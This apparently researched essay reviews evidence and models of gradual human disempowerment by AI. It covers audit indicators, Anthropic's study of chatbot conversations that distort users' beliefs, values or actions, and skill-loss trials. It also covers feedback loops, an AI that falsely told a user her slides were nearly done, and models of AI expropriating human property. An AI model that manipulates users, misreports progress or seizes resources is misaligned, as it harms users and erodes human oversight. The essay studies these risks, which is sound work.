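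Auditors can plant errors to help distinguish careful reviewers from those who reject AI recommendations at random. If an auditor adds 50 recommendations with known mistakes, a careful reviewer should catch most of them, while one who rejects 2% of recommendations at random would catch about one. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether the screener reacts. In an office that decides welfare claims, the auditor would have to withdraw each planted decision before it reached a real person.

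A commenter on the measurement post objected that such tests favour failures that are easy to script, and miss institutions that respond slowly to errors their staff have correctly identified. Auditors could partly address this by timing how long the organisation takes to reverse a planted decision, not just how long staff take to flag it. They would still learn little about whether people influence the system's goals, because a reviewer may catch every wrongly refused claim and have no say over how strict the system is.

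### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contain

The most detailed data on individuals come from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In January 2026 two of its researchers, with Douglas and Duvenaud, published *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values.

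One example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. In reality distortion, a chatbot might convince the person that the forest is only degraded scrubland. In value judgement distortion, it might pressure someone who cares about wildlife into ranking economic needs above it. In action distortion, it might draft a public comment for the person that misstates their position.

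Chat logs rarely show what someone truly values or does next, so the researchers rated the potential for each kind of distortion. At the severe end, the chatbot confirms a delusion, or the user hands over moral judgement altogether or lets it make decisions across many parts of life. A small Claude model filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as routine coding, and a larger one rated the rest. Anthropic's summary gives these approximate rates:

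| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These severe rates are low, but if a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. The overall rate could therefore rise just because more people talked to a chatbot about their personal lives.

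The researchers also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis. Severe attachment to Claude appeared in about 1 in 1,200, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500, and extreme deference to it as an authority in 1 in 3,900. The potential for disempowerment tended to rise with each condition. Users with at least moderate attachment most commonly treated Claude as a substitute therapist, and many others treated it as a romantic partner.

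Signs that users had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and said they regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message may never return to tell Claude. Users asked for verdicts and scripts and mostly accepted them without argument, and Claude seldom pushed them to do so.

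The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it took months, so the releases can't fully explain it. Conversations on risky topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide, or better models may have drawn fewer complaints about simple failures, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback. The data can't separate these causes, and users who rate conversations may not be representative of all users.

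Anthropic was studying its own product, with its own models as judges, and outsiders cannot inspect the conversations. The company did publish unfavourable results, and the researchers released their rating instructions so that others could repeat the work. The accuracy check is weaker. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". If a tenth of the moderate cases of reality distortion were actually severe, the severe rate would rise by about half.

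The study's biggest limit as evidence about gradual disempowerment is that it measures individuals, one conversation at a time. An electorate could have accurate beliefs and authentic values and still have no power. The researchers write that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the patterns they measured. Their definition also leaves out lost skills unless people need those skills to see accurately, judge for themselves or act on their values. The figures would be more useful for measuring collective influence if researchers could link them to public acts, for example by checking whether AI-drafted comments on a planning proposal differ from what their senders believe.

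### People who feel more capable

Interviews give a very different picture. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of whom used chatbots every day. Between April and July 2025, participants recorded examples of their use, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices.

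Most participants felt that AI had made them more able to shape their own lives, and this feeling was a stronger reason to keep using it than its accuracy. A business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the slides herself and kept using the chatbot, partly because she believed it had helped her leave a religious cult.

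Participants felt gains in getting tasks done, thinking clearly, managing emotions and dealing with other people. They reported fewer gains in navigating institutions, and generally didn't feel that AI gave them more say over government, the labour market or technology itself. One German participant spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. The Claude study could not observe this gap between individual and collective influence. The gap suggests that surveys should ask about the two separately, since people may be right that they have more control over their lives and still have less say in how their country changes.

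The same conversation could be scored in opposite ways from interviews and chat logs. A participant called Angela, who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends, called her chatbot her adviser and "big sister". She credited it with helping her to leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. In the interviews, this counts as a large gain in agency. A model reading her chats might have marked vulnerability, attachment and a chatbot passing judgement on her partner. To tell which reading is right, we would need to know whether her beliefs about the partner and the manager were true, and whether she still endorses what she did. The disagreement matters because participants with unstable lives reported the biggest gains, while vulnerable users in the Claude study had more disempowering conversations.

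The interview study is small and not representative. Google, which sells one of the chatbots that participants used, funded the study and employs several of its authors. The study also records what people believe about their abilities, and Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory. A study that followed the same people for several years, with access to their chats and independent evidence of what happened to them, could check both kinds of measurement.

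### Has anyone published a Gradual Disempowerment Index?

In the interview with Wiblin, recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud said that his co-author Deger Turan and others were trying to create a "Gradual Disempowerment Index". Turan runs Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. As of October 2026, no version of the index appears to be public. Duvenaud said the index is difficult to create because its makers have to define what it means for a group to want something, and then estimate what would have happened if the group had wanted something else.

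Metaculus and Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, have published a different index, the U.S. Democracy Threat Index. Participants forecast specific events, such as whether courts will refer officials for contempt, with a $10,000 prize pool for accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* welcomes this approach because older democracy indices rely on expert opinion, which sceptics can dismiss.

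A disempowerment index could use this format. Forecasters might estimate the chance that a large company will give an AI system a binding vote on its board by 2030, or that a legislature will pass a bill whose sponsors admit they haven't read it. The questions would have clear answers, but someone would still have to choose events that track human influence. An index of dramatic events could also stay flat while influence declined through routine ones.

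### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator works as long as it tracks what people care about. Once someone earns money or approval by improving the number, they will look for the easiest way to improve it, which may leave the underlying problem untouched. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Kulveit et al. quote a related warning from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects machine learning to make people better at getting whatever they can measure, with slow and harmful results.

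User ratings can be a misleading measure of whether a chatbot has served someone well. In the Claude data, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. Approval fell below average only when users showed signs of having acted against their values or judgement. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. A developer who trains a model to get more thumbs up might therefore unintentionally make it more disempowering.

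The same researchers checked whether Anthropic's training would have that effect. They wrote 360 prompts that invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model (software that scores replies during training) to select the highest-scoring ones. Selecting by this score barely changed the share of disempowering replies. This is better than the increase that raw user approval would suggest, but the score still gave users little protection.

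Indicators of institutional control are just as easy to game. If regulators demanded a 2 per cent override rate, managers could tell staff to reject a few trivial recommendations each day. If platforms had to carry mostly human-made content, people would put their names to AI-made work. A legislature under pressure to pass simpler laws could write one short sentence that leaves the details to an AI system. Planted errors are harder to game, but only if reviewers can't recognise them, so auditors would have to keep changing the errors and stop the organisation from seeing them in advance. Publishing several indicators that fail in different ways also helps, because faking improvement in all of them at once may be harder than giving people real control.

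### What could be running by late 2028

Statistical offices already publish labour share and consumer spending, so someone could create an economic series just by combining the two and keeping it updated. AI companies could apply the published Claude rating instructions to their own chatbots within months. For the results to be credible, an outside auditor would have to draw the sample and have people re-rate some of the severe cases. Surveys that ask separately about control over one's own life and influence over society could also start within months.

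Legislatures could require drafters to disclose with each bill where they used AI, although two years of disclosures would provide little more than a baseline. Measuring the audiences for human-made and AI-made content would require platforms to label content and release the figures, either voluntarily or because governments force them to. AI's share of output and its unsupervised spending will probably take longer to measure, since both need agreed definitions and new reporting duties. Researchers comparing policy with public opinion could not report by 2028 if they first asked their questions in 2026 and allowed four years for each decision.

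Planted-error tests should be funded first because they show directly whether the people who are supposed to make a decision still make it, and they require no national statistics or theory of collective influence. A single benefits office that already logs how its staff respond to AI recommendations could run a pilot within a year.

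## Which feedback loops would matter most, and which would push back?

A test with planted errors can show that the people in one office have stopped making the decisions. That loss of human decision-making may stay small or spread, depending on the feedback loops it sets off. A feedback loop is a chain of effects that either amplifies the change that started it (a reinforcing loop) or counteracts it (a balancing loop). Gradual disempowerment happens only if the reinforcing loops outweigh the balancing ones. Nobody has yet measured a reinforcing loop from end to end, but researchers have studied some of the individual links.

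### Four reinforcing loops

The lobbying loop starts when a company replaces staff with AI and spends some of the savings on lobbyists and campaign donations. Politicians then loosen the rules on AI, and more companies automate. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the rules already favour machines, because employing a person involves a minimum wage and social security contributions, while AI has few equivalent costs. They cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes, as a precedent for the political half of the loop. But the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to under 12 per cent in 2022, so this kind of loop can break even after running for a long time.

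In the revenue loop, AI profits replace wages, so a government collects more of its taxes from AI companies and less from workers. It then has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, and more reason to help the companies that fund it, which speeds up automation. That last step is the least certain, because a government that wanted more money from AI companies might tax them harder, which could slow automation.

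The skill loop can begin with a single person who hands a task to AI, practises it less, gets worse at it and hands over more. Expectations alone can start the same process across a profession. If medical students think AI will soon read X-rays, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals that can't find radiologists will then need the AI.

In the culture loop, AI systems make or choose more of what people watch and read, and people get used to AI in new roles, which increases demand for it. Avoiding AI also becomes harder when friends' jokes, news and conversations all pass through it. Kulveit and his co-authors give an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads through machines. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile persona called Sydney. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models,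 some of which now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and developers trained their chatbots not to behave that way.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins with culture, because culture forms the values with which people govern the economy and the state. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, citing only a work from 2014. But in a large experiment around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months instead of one chosen by an algorithm. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes barely changed. Three months is too short to rule out a slow cultural shift, but the result gives little support for the claim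 that culture comes first.

Only the lobbying loop clearly depends on competition between companies, so controlling competition would not fully solve the problem, as Douglas warns. A monopoly's staff could still forget how to do their work, and someone may prefer an AI companion to a friend even if no company gains an edge over its rivals. Even under the single world government in Douglas's thought experiment, officials could still use AI to flatter their superiors, build coalitions and buy votes.

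### Using one system to correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy system to repair a failing one can backfire by shifting the burden onto the healthy one. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. This would replace lost wages, but people who used to fund the state would now depend on it, and the government would gain power over them because it could stop their payments. Similarly, a government that protects the public from manipulative AI content has to decide what counts as manipulative, which gives it power over what citizens read. Voters could limit that power if they had more direct control of the state, but then any influence of AI-made culture on what voters want would also have more effect on the state.

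The argument identifies a real side effect but doesn't show that it outweighs the benefit. Pensioners in many countries live largely on state payments, yet politicians are afraid of upsetting them. But pensioners have advantages that people displaced by AI might lack. They paid in while they worked, and today's workers defend pensions because they expect to need them. Whether elections alone would protect people without those advantages is more a question about institutions than about feedback loops.

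*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes limiting AI's influence through measures such as taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight, but Kulveit and his co-authors expect these to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more profit companies lose by following such a rule, the harder they will try to get around it. Countries that adopt the rules may also lose economic weight to countries that don't. The most powerful economies would then be those where people have the least influence.

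### How strong do the links have to be?

A reinforcing loop does not necessarily run out of control. The following model is purely illustrative. It has only two systems, and its numbers are invented. Let e be the loss of human influence in the economy and s the loss in the state, both in points below a starting level. Each loss heals at rate a, for instance because people win new legal rights or find new kinds of work, and each feeds the other at rate b:

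e' = −ae + bs

s' = −as + be

Here e' and s' are the yearly rates of change. Adding the two equations gives (e + s)' = (b − a)(e + s), so the total loss shrinks if healing is faster than feeding and grows if it is slower. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a shock fades by about 10 per cent a year. With b = 0.3, it grows at 10 per cent a year and doubles in about seven years. The table shows the effects of a shock that initially reduces people's influence by 10 points in the economy and not at all in the state.

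| Years after the shock | Economy, b = 0.1 | State, b = 0.1 | Economy, b = 0.3 | State, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 |

After one year, the economic loss is almost the same in both cases. Even with b = 0.3, the loss keeps falling for more than two and a half years before it starts to rise. Damage builds up in the state while the loss is falling, but anyone watching only the economic indicators during that time would think the shock was passing.

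If the links differ in strength, the total loss keeps growing only when the product of the two feeding rates exceeds the product of the two healing rates. Suppose both healing rates are 0.2, the economy feeds the state at 0.6, and the state feeds the economy at 0.05. The feeding rates multiply to 0.03 and the healing rates to 0.04, so the shock eventually fades. A weak link can therefore stop the loop even when the other link is much stronger, though in this example the loss would keep growing if the economy fed the state at more than 0.8.

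Constant rates are the model's least realistic feature. The disempowerment argument implies that recovery gets harder as people lose influence. If b is 0.1 and the recovery rate a starts at 0.2 but falls by 0.01 for every point lost, the model has a tipping point at 10 points. Equal losses in both systems fade below it and grow above it. But losses might also provoke resistance. If b is 0.3 and a rises from 0.2 by 0.01 for every point lost, equal losses level off at 10 points. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is about whether losses would weaken recovery or strengthen it.

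### Does a state stop listening when it stops needing taxes?

Oil offers the best evidence on the link between state revenue and responsive government, because it also gives governments income that doesn't come from their citizens' work. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. He found tentative support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spending high, which reduces public demand for a say in government. They can pay for larger security forces. Their people may also be slower to move into industrial and service jobs, which tend to make a population more politically assertive.

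Comparisons between countries can mislead, however, because a country that never developed other industries may depend on oil and lack democracy for the same underlying reason. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over time, using data back to 1800. They found no sign that countries became more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

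Andersen and Ross re-examined that analysis and argued that it averages over two different periods. They argued that the harm to democracy appears only from around the 1970s, when many oil-producing governments took control of the industry from foreign companies and kept far more of the income. If they are right that the effect depends on who collects the money, the revenue loop would work only in countries whose governments manage to tax AI profits. Many countries have no large AI company to tax, so their governments might rely on workers' taxes for longer.

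The dispute has since narrowed. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed the research and concluded that oil helps authoritarian governments last. Ross is a party to the dispute, but even his conclusion is not enough to support the argument about AI. It explains why some dictatorships survive, whereas the worry about AI is that established democracies will stop responding to their citizens.

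Norway is the usual counterexample. When companies found a major oilfield off its coast in 1969, Norwegian men and women had been able to vote for over half a century. The government later put its oil income into a national fund and limited annual spending from it to roughly the fund's expected return. Norwegians still pay high taxes, so their state still needs them to work. Norway shows that a democracy can decide not to depend on a windfall, but not what happens when a democracy has no other large source of revenue, a situation AI might create.

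### Do people lose the skills they hand to AI?

The most widely discussed evidence for the skill loop comes from a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose hospitals had introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen during camera examinations of the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,443 examinations done without the AI, some before the hospitals introduced it and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. In the subtitle of *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a summary for other gastroenterologists, Zhou (2025) asked whether AI was making doctors worse.

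*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects several early objections to the study. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths also didn't fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill.

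A Norwegian trial then found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations at first, 39.5 per cent with AI, and 36.3 per cent after it was withdrawn. After adjustment for differences between patients, their detection rates in the first and last phases were about equal. The six experienced doctors' rates hardly changed.

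The Norwegian result offers limited reassurance. For the experienced doctors, the range of statistical uncertainty includes a fall from 28 per cent to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. As Pedersen and colleagues suggest, skill may dip during use and recover afterwards. That recovery would be reassuring if people used AI only temporarily, but the skill loop concerns people who keep using it.

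Randomised experiments give stronger evidence of cause and effect, though only for short tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports three of them, with 1,222 people who solved mathematics problems or answered questions about a text. Participants did better with AI, but when they lost access, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The paper also describes an earlier study in which practising mathematics with GPT-4 harmed high-school students' later unaided work. A version designed to work more like a tutor did less harm, so the design of an AI system can evidently weaken the link between using AI and doing worse without it.

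None of this tests whether people who have lost skill then delegate more, which is the other half of the loop. People who give up quickly might go back to the chatbot, but irritation with an AI tool can also make people use it less. Some endoscopists found the AI's alert sound especially disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues think experienced doctors may have been reluctant to make full use of the AI.

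Several mathematical models fill in the missing half by assumption. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), a boundary separates people who keep learning from people who drift into permanent delegation, and better AI moves the boundary so that more people end up delegating permanently. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) assumes that people delegate more whenever AI outperforms them, and that others who delegate add social pressure to do the same. In that model, taking the AI away can't restore skill that has nearly vanished, because people need some remaining skill to relearn. That assumption is doubtful for one person, since every surgeon started with no surgical skill and learned from someone, but it is more plausible for a profession whose last teachers have retired.

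*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models reliance on an AI adviser as growing with use and fading with disuse, so an adviser that uses its influence now will have more of it later. The model leaves out people who use advice to make their own plans. The paper's example is a driver who is told to turn, guesses that there is traffic ahead, and takes a third route. Such people would weaken the feedback loop, but nobody knows how common they are.

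Delegation may also increase without any loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. A hospital that believed those figures would have a reason to remove doctors from such decisions even if they had lost no skill.

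### The loops that push back

Every loop described so far makes things worse. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this is a central fault of gradual scenarios. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he objects that they include only feedback that reinforces risk, and so describe a society that slides towards catastrophe while its members look on.

His own account starts with what people believe. A false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers act on it, and workers who wrongly blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management will be as angry with AI as if it had caused them. That anger can turn into organised action, as it did when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Psychologists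 have also found that people often resist when they feel someone is taking away a freedom. AI that watches or directs people could provoke this response, which is called reactance.

Jedlička expects this to split societies. People whose livelihoods depend on AI could form one political bloc, and people who have lost work or autonomy to it another. The European Union, China and the United States would also diverge because their laws and institutions differ. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out false because it alarmed people into preventing it.

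The paper Jedlička criticises is less one-sided than he claims. Kulveit and colleagues write that cultural change can create political pressure from below, leading to reforms or even revolution, and that a new stigma against an industry "might cripple its ability to acquire talent." These remarks come in an appendix, but the main text also considers whether people would notice the problem and stop it, and whether the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check. They think neither can be relied on, partly because companies that profit from AI can spend money to sway politicians and the public. Their main answer to revolt is that AI surveillance and policing could suppress it. That answer works only once the AI is in place, because a government facing an earlier revolt would still need human police officers to stop it. Jedlička's objection therefore holds best for the early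 and middle years of the transition.

Reactions to AI so far provide some support for both sides. Jedlička points to hunger strikes in 2025 and reports in 2026 of people trying to sabotage models by feeding them corrupted training data. He also cites surveys showing that the public is ambivalent about AI's effect on jobs and about whether to trust it. He concedes that the protests are too small to halt AI's spread. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws that several technology companies had supported. The next month, investors and AI executives launched a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. These events show both the lobbying loop and resistance to it, but not which is stronger.

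Jedlička's best example is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. After 148 days, the studios agreed not to require writers to use AI. The writers won because the studios still needed their scripts. If a studio could make a successful film without writers, the same strike would cost it very little. Resistance may therefore be most effective early and weaken as automation proceeds. In the two-system model, the healing rate would first rise with people's losses and later fall, so Jedlička and Kulveit could each be right about different decades.

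Slowing AI down also wouldn't necessarily keep people in charge. Jedlička suggests that the Chinese Communist Party's control over society might help it limit the disruption from AI. By the logic of burden shifting, that would give the party more power without giving Chinese citizens any more. He also accepts that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order for decades, and that gradual disempowerment might proceed for a long time before unrest interrupts it. His critique makes a smooth slide into disempowerment seem less likely, but he doesn't estimate how likely it remains or specify when resistance would win.

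### Which links could researchers estimate soon?

The skill loop is the easiest to study. Hospitals could introduce AI at randomly chosen times while each doctor keeps doing some examinations unaided. They could later make the AI optional and record how often doctors switch it on. This trial could measure both halves of the loop within two or three years, though only for one profession.

Researchers could study an early form of the revenue link in places such as Loudoun County, Virginia, which gets a large share of its local tax revenue from data centres. They could compare how officials treated residents' complaints before and after the money arrived, and do the same for similar counties without data centres. Residents there still vote and work, so the results would be weak evidence about a state that no longer needs its residents. For the culture loop, researchers could give randomly chosen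 people an AI companion for six months and then ask them what they think about laws on AI. Lobbying records show what companies spend, but showing that the money changed a law is harder, because companies may lobby hardest when a vote is already close.

Ranking whole loops is much harder than estimating links, partly because the errors multiply. If researchers know the strength of each of four links only to within a factor of two either way, their highest and lowest estimates for the whole loop will differ by a factor of 256. The links also have no common unit, since a drop in adenoma detection can't be compared directly with a drop in voters' influence. The loops overlap too. If lobbyists won looser rules, that would also speed up delegation and the spread of AI-made culture, so any resulting harm would belong to several loops. And a link that is weak while governments depend on income tax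 may become strong if that dependence ends.

Policymakers may not need to rank the loops, because cutting one link is enough to stop a simple loop. A rule requiring doctors to do every tenth examination without AI would cost relatively little and might preserve their skills, whether or not the skill loop is the most dangerous.

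## Which institutions would still serve people who are no longer economically needed?

A rule that doctors must do some examinations without AI works only if someone enforces it, and the institutions that enforce rules today depend on the public. We can test how much that dependence matters by asking which institutions are robust, meaning that they would still serve people whose labour, taxes or obedience they no longer needed.

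Institutions already serve some people who contribute very little. Five-year-olds don't work or serve in the army, yet a court will stop a relative from stealing a child's inheritance. But the judge and the police who enforce the ruling are adults whom the state needs, and most of them care about children. The robustness test is about what would happen if the state needed nobody. No society has been in that position, so the evidence comes from theoretical models and from groups that were no longer needed while other people still were.

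### Would owning capital keep people rich and in control?

Of these institutions, optimists rely most on property. If AI systems and robots do all the work, the income now paid as wages will go to the machines' owners, who are people. Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, worries mainly about which people. He argues that full automation would make inequality extreme unless the rich became more generous than they have ever been or governments levied a steep, worldwide tax on capital. Ordinary savers might also miss the best investments. He gives the example of xAI, an AI company in which the sultan of Oman could invest directly when American workplace pensions could not.

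Secure property rights do little for people who own almost nothing, and the poorer half of American households holds only about 2.5 per cent of household wealth. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that once machines replace labour, society has less incentive to care about people, and those who already hold power become harder to dislodge.

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that even owners of capital would stay in charge. Even if people started out owning everything and nobody stole from them, he argues, their share would shrink because much of the wealth in a fast-growing economy goes to newcomers. An index fund holds established companies and misses most start-ups, some of which grow large with little outside money. Investors also can't tell in advance what each new venture will earn, so they can't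 charge it the full value of the capital they provide. The venture keeps the difference and reinvests it.

Small losses compound. If the original owners capture 99 per cent of the wealth in each economic "generation", their share halves after about 69 generations. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half, and at 50 per cent the original owners' share would drop below 1 per cent after seven generations. This assumes that each generation's new wealth dwarfs the old. If the economy only doubled each time, and owners kept what they already had while capturing half of the new wealth, their share would fall more slowly, to about 13 per cent after seven generations.

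Whether the newcomers are human matters more than the speed. A human founder who gets rich reduces the old owners' share of wealth but not humanity's. Millidge's conclusion therefore requires AI systems to accumulate wealth themselves, though they might not need to own it legally. For example, a billionaire could set up a foundation whose charter requires AI managers to reinvest all its income forever. After the founder's death, no living person would direct that money.

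Millidge also expects owners to lose control before they lose ownership. Shareholders know much less about a company than its managers do, and someone with a stake in hundreds of companies has little reason to watch any one of them. If the managers were AI systems that thought faster than people, shareholders might still collect dividends but no longer make any decisions. Millidge expects most people to live better than they do now, at least for decades. A commenter under *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* went further and argued that a peaceful loss of relative power need not be bad, if AI systems deserve to inherit the future as human children do.

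Comfort might not last once resources run short. In a 2018 paper that Kulveit and colleagues summarise, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider whether AI could bring back Malthusian conditions, in which a growing population competes for limited resources until many can barely survive. AI systems can multiply quickly, so they might bid necessities up beyond what people can pay, and people might be too weak to defend their property. Duvenaud described to Wiblin a family living in great luxury on one acre while the machine economy keeps doubling. Eventually land or energy becomes scarce, and others begin to see the family as "criminally decadent" for occupying an acre that could support millions of digital minds. Duvenaud called this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument and conceded that people might collect some small rent forever.

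The family could lose its acre without anyone breaking the law, because property tax rises with the price of land. Suppose the land is worth $500,000 and the local property tax is 1 per cent, or $5,000 a year. If AI companies bid up the price of land a hundredfold, the acre would be worth $50 million and the tax would be $500,000 a year. The family would have to sell unless its income rose as fast as land prices or politicians changed the tax.

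### Models that do not take property for granted

Douglas complains in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* that attempts to model this future take property rights for granted. Kulveit explains in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or company. It protects the owner only if the state has enough force to uphold it, can see when someone violates it, and is willing to act. Economists who assume that property is secure are therefore also making an assumption about who governs.

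*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) acknowledges that a sufficiently capable AI might disregard human property rights and set people's incomes at zero, but assumes for the rest of its analysis that this does not happen. This is a reasonable way to compare tax policies because the assumption is explicit, but it gives no reason to believe that the property rights would hold.

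Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, does model the choice to respect property. He imagines an AI system that cares nothing for people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. If people can punish theft, for instance by limiting its electricity, and doing so costs them less than the theft would, the system buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, it takes only part of the zinc, because otherwise people would move their production to a rival's territory. If people have nowhere to go, it may still prefer to tax them every year, because people who lose everything stop producing. Thompson shows that it prefers taxing to stealing when:

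δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The system can take everything now, which yields S, and then take s in each later year from people who have stopped trying, or it can collect a tax of T every year. It values next year's zinc at δ times today's, where δ is between 0 and 1. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, it chooses the tax as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be that patient.

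This restraint disappears if people no longer produce anything. Suppose they own 100 units of zinc and will never make more. Taxing them 40 units a year only takes the same 100 units more slowly, so any system with δ below 1 would rather steal them all at once. In Thompson's final scenario, where the system has only one chance to steal, people protect themselves by refusing to produce a surplus until the system pays in advance. This protection also works only if people can make something the system wants.

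Thompson thinks people would go on producing because of comparative advantage: the AI system would have better uses for its own time. Kulveit replies that a system that can start another copy of itself gives up very little by doing a job. Human labour might then still have some value, but it could be worth one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. Only the version of Thompson's model with punishment clearly passes the robustness test. In that version, people's property is safe because they still control the electricity.

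*The case for AI property rights* (Guive Assadi, 2026) argues that property rights could protect people even if they produced nothing and lived entirely off what they owned. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, when they could change the law and easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would fear being next, and would stop working and investing. He cites the economic collapse that followed when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and took peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921. If AI systems owned property, they would have the same reason to leave human owners alone.

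Assadi says his argument fails if one AI system becomes so dominant that nobody can threaten it, or if AI systems can coordinate well enough to rob people without ever turning on one another. He puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software, which could produce a single dominant system, at 5 to 10 per cent. AI systems might also settle on a rule that only they can own property, though he doubts that they would see people and AI as naturally opposing sides.

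History suggests that such rules can work. Henry VIII closed England's monasteries in the 1530s and seized their land, yet people eagerly bought it from him, confident that he would not take it back. A seizure gives investors reason to fear only if something similar could plausibly happen to them. A coalition of AI systems could also avoid causing panic by taking property a little at a time. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, covers partial expropriation as one objection.

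Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), also propose giving AI systems basic rights under private law, as a foundation for further regulation. But as Assadi points out, this assumes that AI systems will want to buy human labour, so the proposal fails the robustness test.

### Britain, India and Japan

Proponents of the disempowerment argument often point to the British aristocracy. In the 1870s, a few thousand families owned most of Britain's land and still dominated its politics. Within about fifty years they had lost most of that power, largely without violence. Duvenaud says they mostly failed to share in the new industrial wealth and ended up a little poorer in absolute terms.

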